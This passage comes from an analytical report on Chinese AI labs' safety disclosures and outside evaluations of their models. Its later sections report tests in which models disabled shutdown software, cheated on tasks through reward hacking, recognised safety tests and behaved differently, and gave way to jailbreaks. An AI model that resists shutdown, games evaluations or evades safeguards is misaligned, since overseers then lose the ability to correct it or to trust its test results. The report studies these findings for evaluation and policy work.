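The American companies Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if a model came close to their danger limits, and some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. The Seoul text lets companies change their approach if they publicly explain why, so a revision is not automatically a breach. But the promise not to deploy a model whose risks stay above the threshold has no exception for competition. These companies did keep their promise to publish, and outsiders noticed the weaker promises about conduct only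 because the earlier versions were public. Z.ai had published no framework that outsiders could compare with a later one.

Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open models, whose users can build in the safety controls they need. That may be a fair complaint about the grading, but the Seoul commitments contain no exemption for open weights, so the same argument would not excuse Z.ai either.

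An earlier set of American pledges also had mixed results. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored companies on the pledges they had made starting in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent. The researchers recommend that companies making public commitments also disclose how they meet them, in a way others can verify.

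Five of the six Western signatories in the index kept the basic promise to publish a framework, while none of the three Chinese signatories had done so at the last check. The difference is real, but the numbers are small, and approaching legal deadlines in the United States and Europe gave the American companies another reason to write their frameworks.

Whether a Chinese lab signed a safety pledge is a poor guide to whether it publishes results. Moonshot signed neither pledge but reported safety evaluations for Kimi K2. Z.ai signed both, but by June 2026 it had published no risk tests for GLM-5. DeepSeek, which had not signed the Seoul commitments, published a frontier-risk policy in December 2026.

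### What a signature is worth

A company that signs a pledge at a state body's invitation shows that it is willing to be seen to comply, but evidence about its practice has to come from later documents. CAICT belongs to the ministry that makes industrial policy for these companies, so refusing its invitation might lose them some goodwill. Signing has almost no downside as long as nobody checks, so a lab with an excellent testing team and a lab with none would both have reason to sign. A missing signature is hardly more informative, because Moonshot and StepFun may never have received an invitation. The same caution applies to the Seoul commitments, where two governments invited the companies and Mistral signed without producing a framework.

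A pledge may still help predict regulation. If the alliance's earlier work led to binding rules, as Singer argues, the July 2025 wording on misuse is better evidence of what officials may require in a few years than of what labs test today.

To check whether a lab is keeping its pledge, readers can look for a test result for a named model that the company published under its own name by the day of release and compared with a limit it had set beforehand. A lab that only wants to look compliant can sign a pledge, supply a paragraph for a shared website and even write a framework without running any tests, but it would have to make up such a result. A bad result, or a release delayed because of one, would be stronger evidence, because neither pledge requires a company to publish its failures. DeepSeek's next major model will be the first chance to check for such evidence under the company's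 new policy.

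## Comparing labs to test why they stay silent

A buyer or an official who finds no test results needs to know why they are missing. The lab may have tested its model and kept the results private, in which case it may show them to a serious customer, or it may never have run the tests. Comparing the nine developers in SemiAnalysis's count helps to separate these cases because they share one government. If some publish more than others, national policy alone can't explain the difference.

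### Five explanations and what they predict

The most familiar explanation is political caution, meaning that a lab fears a published result will anger officials in Beijing, or give them or Washington a reason to restrict it. A milder explanation is a norm of discretion, where people in the industry think it proper to raise risks with officials rather than in public, and don't feel threatened. A lab may also have little testing to report. It may have commercial motives, such as guarding secrets, launching quickly or skipping documents that few buyers ask for. Or it may want to test more but lack the staff or computing power.

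All five explanations predict that Chinese labs publish little, so the low overall rate does not favour any of them. They make different predictions about which labs publish, when, and on what subject.

| Explanation | Labs that would publish most | Timing | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political caution | Those with least to lose from officials | Less after each new restriction | Refusals and methods, rarely dangerous abilities or incidents |
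| Norm of discretion | Hardly any, with small differences between them | Only once officials have seen the results | General practices, no bad news about a named model |
| Little testing to report | Those with researchers who work on safety | Whenever the researchers finish | Content, which labs must test, and hardly anything on frontier risk |
| Commercial motives | Those whose customers or investors care | At launch if it helps sales, otherwise late or never | Whatever makes the model look good |
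| Lack of staff or compute | The largest and richest | Weeks or months late | Cheap automated tests first |

More than one explanation can be true of the same lab, and some of the predictions overlap.

### Z.ai has the most to fear and keeps publishing

SemiAnalysis found that Z.ai had published at least one safety result every year since 2022, which is evidence against the idea that fear of officials keeps labs quiet. If it did, Z.ai should be among the quietest, because it has state investors, wants a second listing on the mainland, and has been on the American Entity List since January 2025. It kept publishing after the sanctions. Its results are not extensive, however, and in June 2026 the Future of Life Institute found no published risk tests for GLM-5.

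Z.ai also published results on how well its model finds security holes, the subject that political caution should suppress most. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that the new model scored 84.5 percent on the hacking benchmark CyberGym, just above the 83.8 percent of Anthropic's Mythos 5, one of the strongest American models. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can verify real vulnerabilities, it scored 54.4 percent, more than double its predecessor's result. Z.ai had attended the commerce ministry's meetings about limiting foreign access to the most capable Chinese models, and it announced these results about five weeks after Reuters reported the meetings.

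The example has weaknesses. Z.ai was already under sanctions, so it had less to lose in Washington than its competitors. Its ties to the state may also have made it more willing to publish, if officials trust it. But if state ties can explain both why labs publish and why they stay silent, political caution is of very little use for predicting which labs will publish.

Commercial motives fit the launch material better. Z.ai, two universities and several security companies used GLM-5.3 to find 2,436 verified vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, including Android, Windows and macOS. ChinaTechNews describes this as red-teaming, but the number mainly shows how good the model is at finding them, and gives little evidence of whether it would refuse to do so for a criminal. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques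 got past the model's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests by Anthropic, a competitor.

Safety reports can also work as advertising. The Chinese technology site Leikeji argues that American labs' alarming reports attract far more attention than an ordinary product launch, because the public assumes that a riskier model is more advanced. If so, commercial motives can encourage disclosure as well as discourage it, and labs would tend to disclose results that make a model look powerful.

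Z.ai's decision to delay releasing GLM-5.3's weights is harder to classify. ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a researcher at the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI who believed no Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. An open-weight lab may lose users by waiting, but it may also keep developers on its paid service for longer. Whatever its motive, Z.ai gave its reason publicly, which a strong norm of discretion would have discouraged.

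### The richest companies publish least

If labs stayed silent for lack of staff or compute, the richer companies (Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu) would publish most, but in SemiAnalysis's count they publish at about a third of the start-ups' rate. Counting every small model separately may explain some of that gap, but neither these figures nor the Future of Life Institute's grades suggest that the richer companies are ahead. Alibaba Cloud was graded just behind DeepSeek in December 2025 and level with Z.ai the following July.

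The large companies also employ people with the right skills. Tencent's Xuanwu Lab was one of the groups that worked with the start-up Z.ai on GLM-5.3, so Tencent has staff who can probe a model's hacking ability. Basic tests need little computing power. The content assessment for a government filing covers about 2,600 answers, a tiny fraction of what a popular chatbot produces in a day.

Shortages are a better explanation when the missing tests are expensive, such as long trials of autonomous agents or studies with trained biologists. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) reports that several people at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 told Graylin that American chip controls leave labs with fewer resources for testing and make them more likely to cut corners. They may be right, but export controls and blacklistings were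 also their main grievance against Washington, so they had a reason to stress the point.

Technicians at Moonshot told a group of foreign visitors in the spring of 2026 that safety research was "overrated", and that a company with so little compute had no great need to study the dangers of superintelligence, according to China Chatbot's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs*, by a China Media Project writer who was in the group. Moonshot might therefore not want to run such tests, whether or not it had the compute. But it published safety evaluations for Kimi K2 in 2025, so staff who think little of research on superintelligence may still report ordinary safety results.

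The start-ups' lead may have more to do with their need for attention. One Moonshot researcher told the visitors that without open source "no-one knows who we are". A young company that wants foreign developers to take it seriously has to write detailed technical reports, and it can add a safety section with little extra work. Alibaba and Tencent already have plenty of customers. Graylin found that foreign demand had become the main source of growth for Chinese labs. If buyers' questions drive disclosure, labs should publish results more often as foreign sales rise, starting with those that sell most abroad.

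The timing of results also suggests commercial motives or small teams rather than fear. The late results in SemiAnalysis's count typically came about six weeks after launch. A lab that feared a result would more likely never publish it, while one that was in a hurry or had few people to write the report would launch first and publish when it could. China Chatbot's writer found that labs were under pressure to get agents to market as fast as possible.

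### Some unpublished results almost certainly exist

A lab that has filed a chatbot with the CAC almost certainly has content-safety scores above the regulator's pass mark. SemiAnalysis would have counted these scores if labs had published them for named models, but it found results of any kind for only 31 releases.

A lack of testing can't explain why labs withhold those content scores. Nor can a lack of compute, because the lab has already done the work. Political caution is also a weak explanation for hiding a passing grade in the government's own test. More likely, labs see no benefit in publishing it, or regard the assessment as a private matter between themselves and the regulator. (A foreign customer might also be unimpressed by a high score for avoiding subversion.)

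For frontier risk, the case that labs have little to report is much stronger. Graylin found that the leading labs generally treat safety as compliance with rules they already find burdensome. Contacts close to the regulators told him that labs give fairly little attention to chemical, biological and nuclear misuse, and that loss of control is largely absent from their priorities. Researchers at several labs similarly told China Chatbot's writer that their own work dealt with the immediate problems of current models.

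Even here, some labs do more than they publish. A developer who trained agents at one of the companies told the visitors that the hardest part was stopping the agent from hacking websites. The team had written an internal safety framework, drawing on the work of METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI systems. In September 2025 the South China Morning Post reported, citing unnamed sources, that DeepSeek had evaluated its models for frontier risks. Chang and Hsiao summarise that story in *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny* and add that the scope, timing and results were not public.

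### What stock-market rules brought out

A stock-market listing helps test why labs stay silent, because securities rules make a company disclose things it might prefer to keep quiet. If labs were silent only because nobody required them to disclose, Z.ai and MiniMax should have disclosed more when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026.

Their listing documents and later filings seem to have added very little about particular models. SemiAnalysis counted releases until mid-September 2026 and found only three, across all nine developers, whose safety work was mentioned solely in press or investor accounts, and those mentions included no results. Z.ai had been listed for almost five months when the Future of Life Institute found no details of GLM-5's safety evaluations. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu have been listed for years and are in the group that publishes least.

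A prospectus warns shareholders about things that could reduce the value of their shares, such as sanctions, lawsuits or new regulations. A company can describe the risk that its model will produce harmful content without saying how often that happens. Listing on a stock exchange may still change a lab's behaviour by giving it investors to impress.

### Who talks about frontier risk

Frontier risk is not a forbidden subject in China, since scientists at state universities write about it. SemiAnalysis examined 102 Chinese texts on AI safety and found that technical scientists raised frontier risk or loss of control in 86 percent of theirs, compared with 22 percent for legal scholars and 23 percent for officials. The exact percentages are unreliable because the 102 texts are divided among several groups, but the gap between scientists and everyone else is too large to dismiss.

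The survey is strong evidence against a general taboo. It is weaker evidence about labs, because a professor who warns about runaway AI doesn't need a licence for a chatbot and isn't admitting anything about a product. A norm of discretion could allow such warnings and still discourage a company from saying that its own model failed a test.

SemiAnalysis also found that five of the nine labs' founders or chief executives had said nothing in public about frontier safety. In one respect, their silence is more revealing than a missing test report, because they could discuss safety briefly in an interview without using researchers or chips or giving away secrets. Either caution or a lack of interest could explain it.

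Tang Jie, the Tsinghua professor who founded Z.ai, is a clear exception. On 11 July 2026 he wrote a nominally internal letter titled "The Great Wave Has Come", addressed to everyone at Z.ai and to partners who care about AI's future. The news site 36Kr published it in full, and 华尔街见闻 reprinted it in *智谱创始人唐杰发布内部信* (2026). Tang announced a two-year plan to invest in four areas: very long tasks, autonomous agents, models that train themselves, and "extreme safety governance". He wrote that he most wanted to emphasise safety.

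Under that heading, Tang promised resources on the order of ten billion (presumably yuan) for mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it makes a decision. That would be about six times 36Kr's figure for the annualised revenue of Z.ai's model platform in March 2026. He also wrote that work on superintelligence and on aligning it with human aims must advance together. He used the state's vocabulary, writing that AI must serve human welfare and "national strategy", and that Z.ai builds China's laws into the values of its models.

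The letter shows that the head of a Chinese lab with close state ties can discuss superintelligence openly without apparent trouble. It is weak evidence of safety practice because it contains no test result, danger threshold or account of who could stop a release. Tang also wants models to rewrite their own code inside a secure test environment so that they improve faster than human engineers could improve them, which would make good testing more urgent. Since Z.ai is a listed company, its accounts may eventually show whether it spent close to the promised sum.

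Tang was also writing at a sensitive time for Z.ai's share price, because early investors had just become free to sell some of their shares. *巨浪已来，还是压力已至？* (AI商业评论, 2026) calls his letter a typical message to the capital market. MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, had written to his staff a day earlier, after swings in his company's shares. He promised to take no pay until the company achieves artificial general intelligence, and to give shares worth 4 percent of the company to long-serving staff and 1 percent to support open source, according to National Business Daily's *“巨浪已来”，智谱创始人唐杰内部信曝光* (2026). Both founders had reason to reassure shareholders, but Tang put safety at the centre of his pitch. His commercial motive doesn't make him insincere, but it does suggest that at least one Chinese lab now expects investors to like hearing about safety.

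### How good is the evidence for discretion?

That expectation conflicts with the usual account of Chinese investors. Chang and Hsiao report that, according to experts, Beijing's wariness of AI risks leads companies to keep quiet to avoid damaging market confidence. The only expert they name on this point, Sarah Sun, heads the AI Governance Exchange, a Singapore nonprofit. She says American companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic publish risk reports partly to help them raise money. Chang and Hsiao write that Chinese companies avoid publicising risks because a model that looks risky will struggle with both regulators and investors.

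The account is plausible, but Chang and Hsiao were summarising another newspaper's report, and it doesn't clearly support a norm of discretion. A company could stay quiet for commercial reasons, to avoid frightening investors, or out of political caution, because regulators might object. A norm would mean that companies regard public discussion of their risks as improper even when it would do them no harm.

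Such a norm could build on existing Chinese law. Besides the duty to report illegal output, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025) lists a 2023 rule that requires providers of deepfake services to report incidents to the CAC. But a lab can report privately to the government and still disclose information publicly. The same document records Anthropic's promise to notify the US government when a model needs stronger protection than the company's basic standard, and Anthropic publishes more than almost any other lab.

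The conduct of state bodies is better evidence. CAICT keeps most of its test scores anonymous, so it apparently finds it acceptable to discuss weaknesses in Chinese models as long as the developers aren't identified. But Chang and Hsiao report that the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory named two DeepSeek models in research warning that AI systems might copy themselves to other machines without human oversight.

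China Chatbot offers a different explanation for why labs vary. In tests of Chinese models, those from Z.ai and Moonshot discussed sensitive subjects such as human rights more readily, while Alibaba's and DeepSeek's kept closer to the party's positions. Its writer suspects that these differences depend more on company culture than on the CAC, which one person on the trip described as fairly hands-off for now. DeepSeek's answers had become visibly more controlled since China's leaders endorsed the company and government services adopted its models.

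This is a hypothesis about censorship, and the writer says it needs more research. The visitors met only a few people at each company, all of them trying to make a good impression. Still, the two labs with the more relaxed models also stand out among the start-ups for their published safety work. Z.ai grew out of a university laboratory, and the visitors found Moonshot's culture among the most research-oriented they saw. Researchers are used to publishing, which might explain Z.ai's annual results more simply than any calculation about officials or customers.

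### Which explanations survive

Commercial motives explain the most. They fit the impressive cyber scores, the late results, the unpublished content assessments and the large companies' poor record. A lack of testing probably explains much of the silence on biological weapons and loss of control, though not all of it if the reports about DeepSeek are true.

A norm of discretion remains a plausible reason why all nine labs publish so little, and especially why they rarely announce bad results, but it is less useful for explaining the differences between them. Political caution is the weakest general explanation, because Z.ai kept publishing under sanctions and released its most sensitive results in a year of new state controls. It could still be decisive in a particular case, such as a leak of user data. Lack of staff or compute may hold back some start-ups, but it is a weak explanation for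 Alibaba's or Tencent's silence.

Nine firms are too few to make this ranking secure. If company size had no effect, the start-ups would still come out ahead about half the time, and one or two prolific labs could produce most of the gap. Z.ai alone presumably supplied at least five of the start-ups' 20 results, one for each year since 2022. It also differs from its competitors in having a professor as founder, a university origin, early sanctions and an early listing. Any of these could explain its record equally well. The firms aren't independent either, because Tencent has invested in all five start-ups.

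Tracking individual labs as their circumstances change would be more informative than comparing labs at one moment. If MiniMax begins publishing frontier tests after winning large foreign customers, that would suggest commercial motives affect what labs disclose. If a lab that has published regularly stops after officials question it, political caution would deserve more weight as an explanation for silence than the record so far supports.

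## Using outside tests of the models

Outsiders can test a Chinese model even when its developer publishes nothing about it. All nine developers in SemiAnalysis's count release at least some open-weight models, so a tester can download those models, run them on rented computers and try thousands of requests without needing permission. To test a closed model, they have to use the company's own service, along with any filters it applies.

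### What a test of the weights can show

Testers can measure what a model can do, what it refuses to do and how it behaves when working on a task unsupervised.

A capability test sets a lower limit on what a model can do. If one team fails to get a model to break into a practice network, another might succeed with more time, better tools or extra training of the model. In tests of refusals, one working jailbreak proves that the model's safeguards have a gap, but a model that withstands thirty attacks may fail against the next. Anyone with the weights can also retrain the model to stop refusing, so a refusal rate describes only the version that the developer released.

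None of these results shows whether the developer ran its own tests, what it knew or who approved the release. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* criticized the system card for DeepSeek's V3.2 for mentioning no safety evaluations. It concluded that DeepSeek appeared to have skipped them, but acknowledged that the company might have run some and kept them private. Outside tests of V3.2 would not have shown which was true. If the model had refused every dangerous request, DeepSeek might have trained it to refuse, or it might have learned to do so from other chatbots' answers in its training data. If it had complied, DeepSeek might have missed the problem, or known about it and released the model anyway.

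An outside result can still affect how a lab's later conduct should be judged. Once someone publishes a serious weakness in a named model, the developer can hardly claim not to know about it, so a successor with the same weakness counts against the lab. This is a reason to record the date of each outside result next to the lab's own releases.

### Tests from inside China

The most detailed Chinese tests for frontier risk come from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, which together wrote the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework of July 2025. (TC260's similarly named AI Safety Governance Framework is a separate, official text.) Their framework sets a yellow line for each danger as an early warning and a red line to mark unacceptable risk. Developers can release a model as usual if it is in the green zone, below the yellow line. A model in the yellow zone, between the two lines, needs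 stronger safeguards, and the developer should stop if a model crosses the red line.

The Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) applied these limits in seven areas, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, deception and self-replication. The study covered about 20 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and four American companies, according to Jack Clark's newsletter Import AI. No model crossed a red line, and none reached the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. Some reasoning models were in the yellow zone for self-replication and for deception and scheming.

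The cyber tests included nine scenarios built on real vulnerabilities and two that required getting past a web firewall. The models did well on simple flaws, but none completed an attack from start to finish. These green cyber results are too old to be much evidence about current Chinese models, since GLM-5.3 and its competitors are far more capable. In biology, the tested models did better than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols.

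An updated assessment from February 2026, also called *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), has harder cyber scenarios and covers agents that go wrong as they add to their own memory and tools. But it covers only five areas and leaves out biological and chemical risks, so a reader worried about pathogens has to use the older results or another source.

The two organisations have since published Framework 2.0, and DeepSeek's new policy refers to its red-line categories, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). That should make the policy easier to check, because DeepSeek and two of the organisations that test Chinese models now use some of the same categories, but they may also miss the same risks.

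#### Concordia's monitoring platform

Concordia also runs the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which tests models from many developers on the same benchmarks. The first version covered 15 developers in four domains: cyberattacks, biology, chemistry and loss of control (Concordia AI, *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, 2025). Each model gets a capability score, a safety score and a risk index based on both.

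The first results varied widely between Chinese companies. Risk indices for DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax models rose sharply and later fell in cyber, biology and chemistry, while the index for Tencent's Hunyuan models rose steeply in biology. The GPT and Claude families stayed low, but the American Grok family became much riskier on loss of control. Weak safeguards were common everywhere. Only 15 percent of all the models refused more than 80 percent of the questions in one set of harmful biology questions.

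Concordia AI launched version 2.0 at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference on 19 July 2026. In August it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Its May report found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated.

Readers judging a lab should look at the safety scores before the index, because a model that becomes much better at hacking can get a worse index even if its developer has worked harder on refusals. A new version of the platform may also include new tests, so part of a rise between versions may come from the change in method.

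#### Tests of a single model

In November 2026 DeepSeek paid Concordia AI to test one of its models. *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (Concordia AI, 2026) found that the model interfered with shutdown in 40 percent of the relevant runs without provider safeguards and in 12 percent with them. The assessment shows how a developer can take part in an outside test without controlling it. The two companies agreed the fee in advance, and DeepSeek had no say in the design, the interpretation or the decision to publish. Concordia tested the model through an API and could not inspect DeepSeek's internal records, so even this test does not show what DeepSeek itself had found.

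A month earlier, Fangcun AI, a Beijing group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, had published 34 evaluations of a smaller DeepSeek model, V4.1 Flash. Reuters' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) called this an unusual public assessment of a domestic model by a Chinese group. The model disabled the shutdown software in 39 percent of tests after a warning that shutdown was imminent. The rate fell to 2 percent when the model was explicitly instructed to allow shutdown.

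The 39 and 40 percent figures come from different models and different tests, so they don't independently confirm each other. Fangcun's two figures are more useful because they show that a single sentence in the instructions can change a result twentyfold. Anyone quoting such a rate should also say what the model had been told.

### Tests from outside China

CAISI, the American government's testing centre, has evaluated several Chinese models. Its first study compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, as Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek* reports. CAISI reported that, with a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. The DeepSeek models also repeated inaccurate Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American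 ones.

The gap in compliance is too large to be due to chance. It is harder to tell how much of it comes from training, because filters around a model can lower the compliance rate considerably, as Concordia's two shutdown figures suggest. A company needs results for the weights alone if it plans to download the model, or results with the filters on if it plans to use the developer's service.

CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put its overall capabilities about eight months behind the frontier, though it was still the most capable Chinese model the centre had assessed (Digital Watch, *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*). In July, a joint British and American evaluation gave Moonshot's Kimi K3 an overall hacking score of 32.2 percent, against an average of 76.2 percent for leading American models (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind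 US rivals in cyberattack ability*). Such results help to show how urgently safeguards are needed. They don't show how carefully Moonshot handled the risk, since a model can be weak at hacking even if its lab never tested for it.

Z.ai's GLM-5.3 has attracted the most attention from foreign testers. Anthropic got past the model's safeguards with simple techniques, and the security company Irregular got it to carry out multistage attacks. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that, in separate evaluations, the model broke its instructions and cheated to reach correct answers.

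#### Gray Swan's tracker

In December 2026, the security start-up Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker that puts Chinese and Western models through the same tests. It has 17 benchmarks and covers 78 models. Its test for reward hacking measures how often an agent cheats to complete an ordinary task. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each model faces 25 scenarios in 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats every variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

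InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that open-weight models from Z.ai, Moonshot and Nvidia were among those that cheated most often, out of 20 tested. Two closed American models cheated even more, Grok 4.7 in 50.9 percent of runs and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, at 0.8 percent. A buyer who judged models by nationality would have avoided Moonshot's Kimi but might have installed Gemini 3.8 Flash, which cheated more often.

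Gray Swan keeps its test items private so they do not end up in training data. This makes the scores harder to inflate than those from a public benchmark, but it also means outsiders have to trust Gray Swan's judgment of what counts as cheating. The test has only 25 scenarios, so small differences in score probably mean little.

### When a model recognises the test

All tests of behaviour rely on a model acting in the test as it would in use. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, undermines these tests because the model may then behave differently.

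Neo Research, a Singapore lab, measured how often models detect safety tests, using a version of Anthropic's misalignment test in which fictional events threaten a model's goals or its continued operation. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports 60 percent for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, 39 percent for Z.ai's GLM 5.1 and 17 percent for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus scored highest, at nearly 80 percent. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models had been close to zero a few months earlier.

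To see how much this could matter, suppose a model misbehaves in a share *f* of all runs, recognises the test in a share *a*, and always behaves well whenever it recognises the test. All its misbehaviour then occurs in the runs where it does not recognise the test, so it misbehaves in a share *f* / (1 − *a*) of those runs. The table uses an invented *f* of 5 percent and treats Neo Research's score as *a*.

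| Model | Evaluation awareness | Failure rate when unaware, if 5% overall |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 17% | 6% |
| GLM 5.1 | 39% | 8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 60% | 12.5% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | Nearly 80% | About 25% |

On these assumptions, four models with the same test result would differ by a factor of four in use. The real distortion could be smaller, because a model that recognises a test doesn't always change its behaviour, or larger, because a model may recognise a test without this appearing in its written reasoning.

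A model that treats a scenario as fictional may behave better because it is being observed, or it may disable the shutdown script because nothing real is at stake. Concordia saw frequent evaluation awareness on its shutdown benchmark and warned readers to interpret the results with care. Its 40 percent figure could therefore be too high or too low as an estimate of what would happen in a real company's systems.

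DeepSeek deserves no credit for its low score. Neo Research attributed the score to weaker reasoning, and V4 Pro's reasoning had included a statement that the scenario was probably fictional. The score also dates from June or earlier, so it describes an older version than the August one, in which Concordia found that awareness was common. Evaluation awareness has to be measured again for each release.

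How often a model shows awareness of being tested also depends on the test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) looked at 3,000 answers per model to questions from MASK, a benchmark for honesty. About 95 percent of the answers from two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models contained no sign of awareness, and hardly any contained an explicit one. These were fairly small models and the study counted only what they wrote, but the contrast makes sense, because a melodramatic story about an AI facing deletion is easier to recognise as a test than a plain question.

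Capability tests are less affected when a model notices it is being tested, because it would have to fail on purpose to distort the results. For tests of behaviour, the most useful reports include how often the model noticed the test and give the results for those runs separately.

### What each tester stands to gain

A tester's position affects which results it looks for and which it publishes, even when the measurements are honest.

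| Tester | Position | Read with most caution |
|---|---|---|
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | State-backed, in China | Findings that no Chinese model is too dangerous |
| Concordia AI | In China, works with and for labs | Comparisons that favour a client or partner |
| Fangcun AI | In China, Tsinghua ties, tests for Tencent | Comparisons that favour a client |
| CAISI | Agency of a rival government | General verdicts on Chinese models |
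| Anthropic | Competitor | Claims about how much worse a rival's safeguards are |
| Gray Swan, Irregular | Commercial | The choice of which dangers to test |

The Shanghai laboratory is close to the authorities. One of its researchers, Wang Yingchun, praised an official safety framework in a commentary on the CAC's website, China Daily reports. Announcing that a leading Chinese model had crossed a red line would be awkward for such an institute. But its favourable 2025 verdict also applied to American models, and it has previously named DeepSeek models in research with worrying findings, so its results deserve more trust than its position alone would suggest. CAICT's tests give AI companies more control, since companies register for them and receive certificates, according to ChinAI.

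Concordia's independence depends partly on its contracts, and its terms with DeepSeek were good. *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* (Stan, 2026) quotes a Concordia manager on the importance of independence for trust. But a consultancy that needs access to Chinese labs has a reason to stay friendly with them. Five Concordia staff and three people from Z.ai wrote *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) in the same month as the DeepSeek report, which used Z.ai's GLM-5.3 for comparison. There is no sign that this affected the results, but readers comparing the two companies should know about it.

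CAISI works for the US government, which has said openly what it wants to prove. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented CAISI's first DeepSeek study as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI", according to MeriTalk's *CAISI report finds American AI dominates, DeepSeek lags*. Washington has reasons to portray Chinese models as both inferior and dangerous, so it is hard to name a finding that would embarrass it. CAISI's individual measurements are more useful than summaries like Lutnick's, because anyone with the same model weights can try to repeat them.

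CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (November 2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 wrote more vulnerable code when a prompt touched on subjects sensitive to the Communist Party. CrowdStrike sells protection from hackers, so it benefits when customers worry about security, but its test is easy to repeat. Neither a content assessment nor an ordinary coding benchmark would be likely to catch this fault.

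A finding is more credible when testers with opposed interests agree on it. CAISI, Anthropic and Concordia have all found that determined users can get past the safeguards of leading Chinese open-weight models. Stan adds that FAR.AI, an American research group, called V4 Pro's safeguards brittle in high-risk areas. A bias against China can't explain Concordia's result, and a wish to please a client would have led it to report stronger safeguards. So it is safe to assume that a downloaded Chinese model has weak protection against a skilled attacker unless tests of that model show otherwise.

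The testers agree less on how far Chinese models lag. CAISI estimated that V4 Pro was eight months behind across all capabilities, while Neo Research thought it was three to six months behind Mythos in hacking, which matches DeepSeek's own public estimate. Both can be right, since a model can be closer to the frontier in hacking than it is overall. The shorter gap is the relevant one for someone worried about cyberattacks.

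### Other signs of safety work

Some evidence does bear on what happens inside a lab, though most of it is weaker than a test report.

The most informative outside tests are those done before a model's release. Stan reports that Tencent had two safety firms, Alice and Fangcun AI, test its Hy4 model before launch in November 2026. That is good evidence that someone at Tencent wanted the results in time to act on them. It doesn't show whether a bad result would have delayed the launch, which we could learn only from an account of how Tencent made the decision.

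Research papers by a lab's staff are moderate evidence of its safety practices. Concordia's newsletter described in October how DeepSeek reduces reward hacking by agents, so DeepSeek has people who understand the problem. A paper is real evidence of practice if it reports that the team used a method on a model the company then released. A paper about a small experimental model mostly shows that staff had time for the research. A lab would also try to reduce reward hacking even if it had no interest in safety, because an agent that cheats on its tasks is a poor product.

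A new department or a burst of hiring is weaker evidence. The same October issue reported that ByteDance had set up a new safety department, but that department may work on content control or cybersecurity, and a company with popular chatbots needs many people for both. Job advertisements are more informative if they name biological misuse or loss of control. Even then, a new team may take a year to affect a release, and the company can close it without announcing it.

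Announced changes to a model are easier to check. Concordia's newsletter reported that month that Moonshot had curbed Kimi's usefulness for cyber offence. For an open-weight version, a tester can give the old and new models the same hacking tasks. If the new one refuses more often but performs just as well once someone removes its safeguards, Moonshot has reduced the model's willingness to help with hacking but not its ability. An improvement in the downloaded weights between versions, such as the one Concordia measured in V4 Pro between April and August, is fairly good evidence of deliberate work, though it could also be a side effect of better training data.

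Testers can also compare a lab's hosted service with its downloadable weights. If the service blocks requests for help with a pathogen but the downloaded model answers them, the company has recognised the danger and built a filter for it. ChinaTechNews points out that such filters aren't included in the download, so the company has also released the model without that protection. It deserves credit for recognising the risk, but it should explain why it released the weights anyway.

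The subject of the blocked requests matters as much as their number. If a lab's hosted service differs from its released weights only on Taiwan or party history, its filters are there to meet the regulator's content rules and are not evidence of how the lab handles frontier risk. A tester should therefore send both versions one set of political questions and another on weapons and hacking, and record the difference between the versions separately for each set.

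## Working out what silence shows

Outside tests describe a model but seldom reveal what its developer did before releasing it. If the developer has published nothing, an observer has to decide how much to infer from its silence. Economists have studied the same problem since the early 1980s in markets where sellers know more about their goods than customers do. Their work helps show when silence is a bad sign and when it means almost nothing.

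### Why silence could mean the worst

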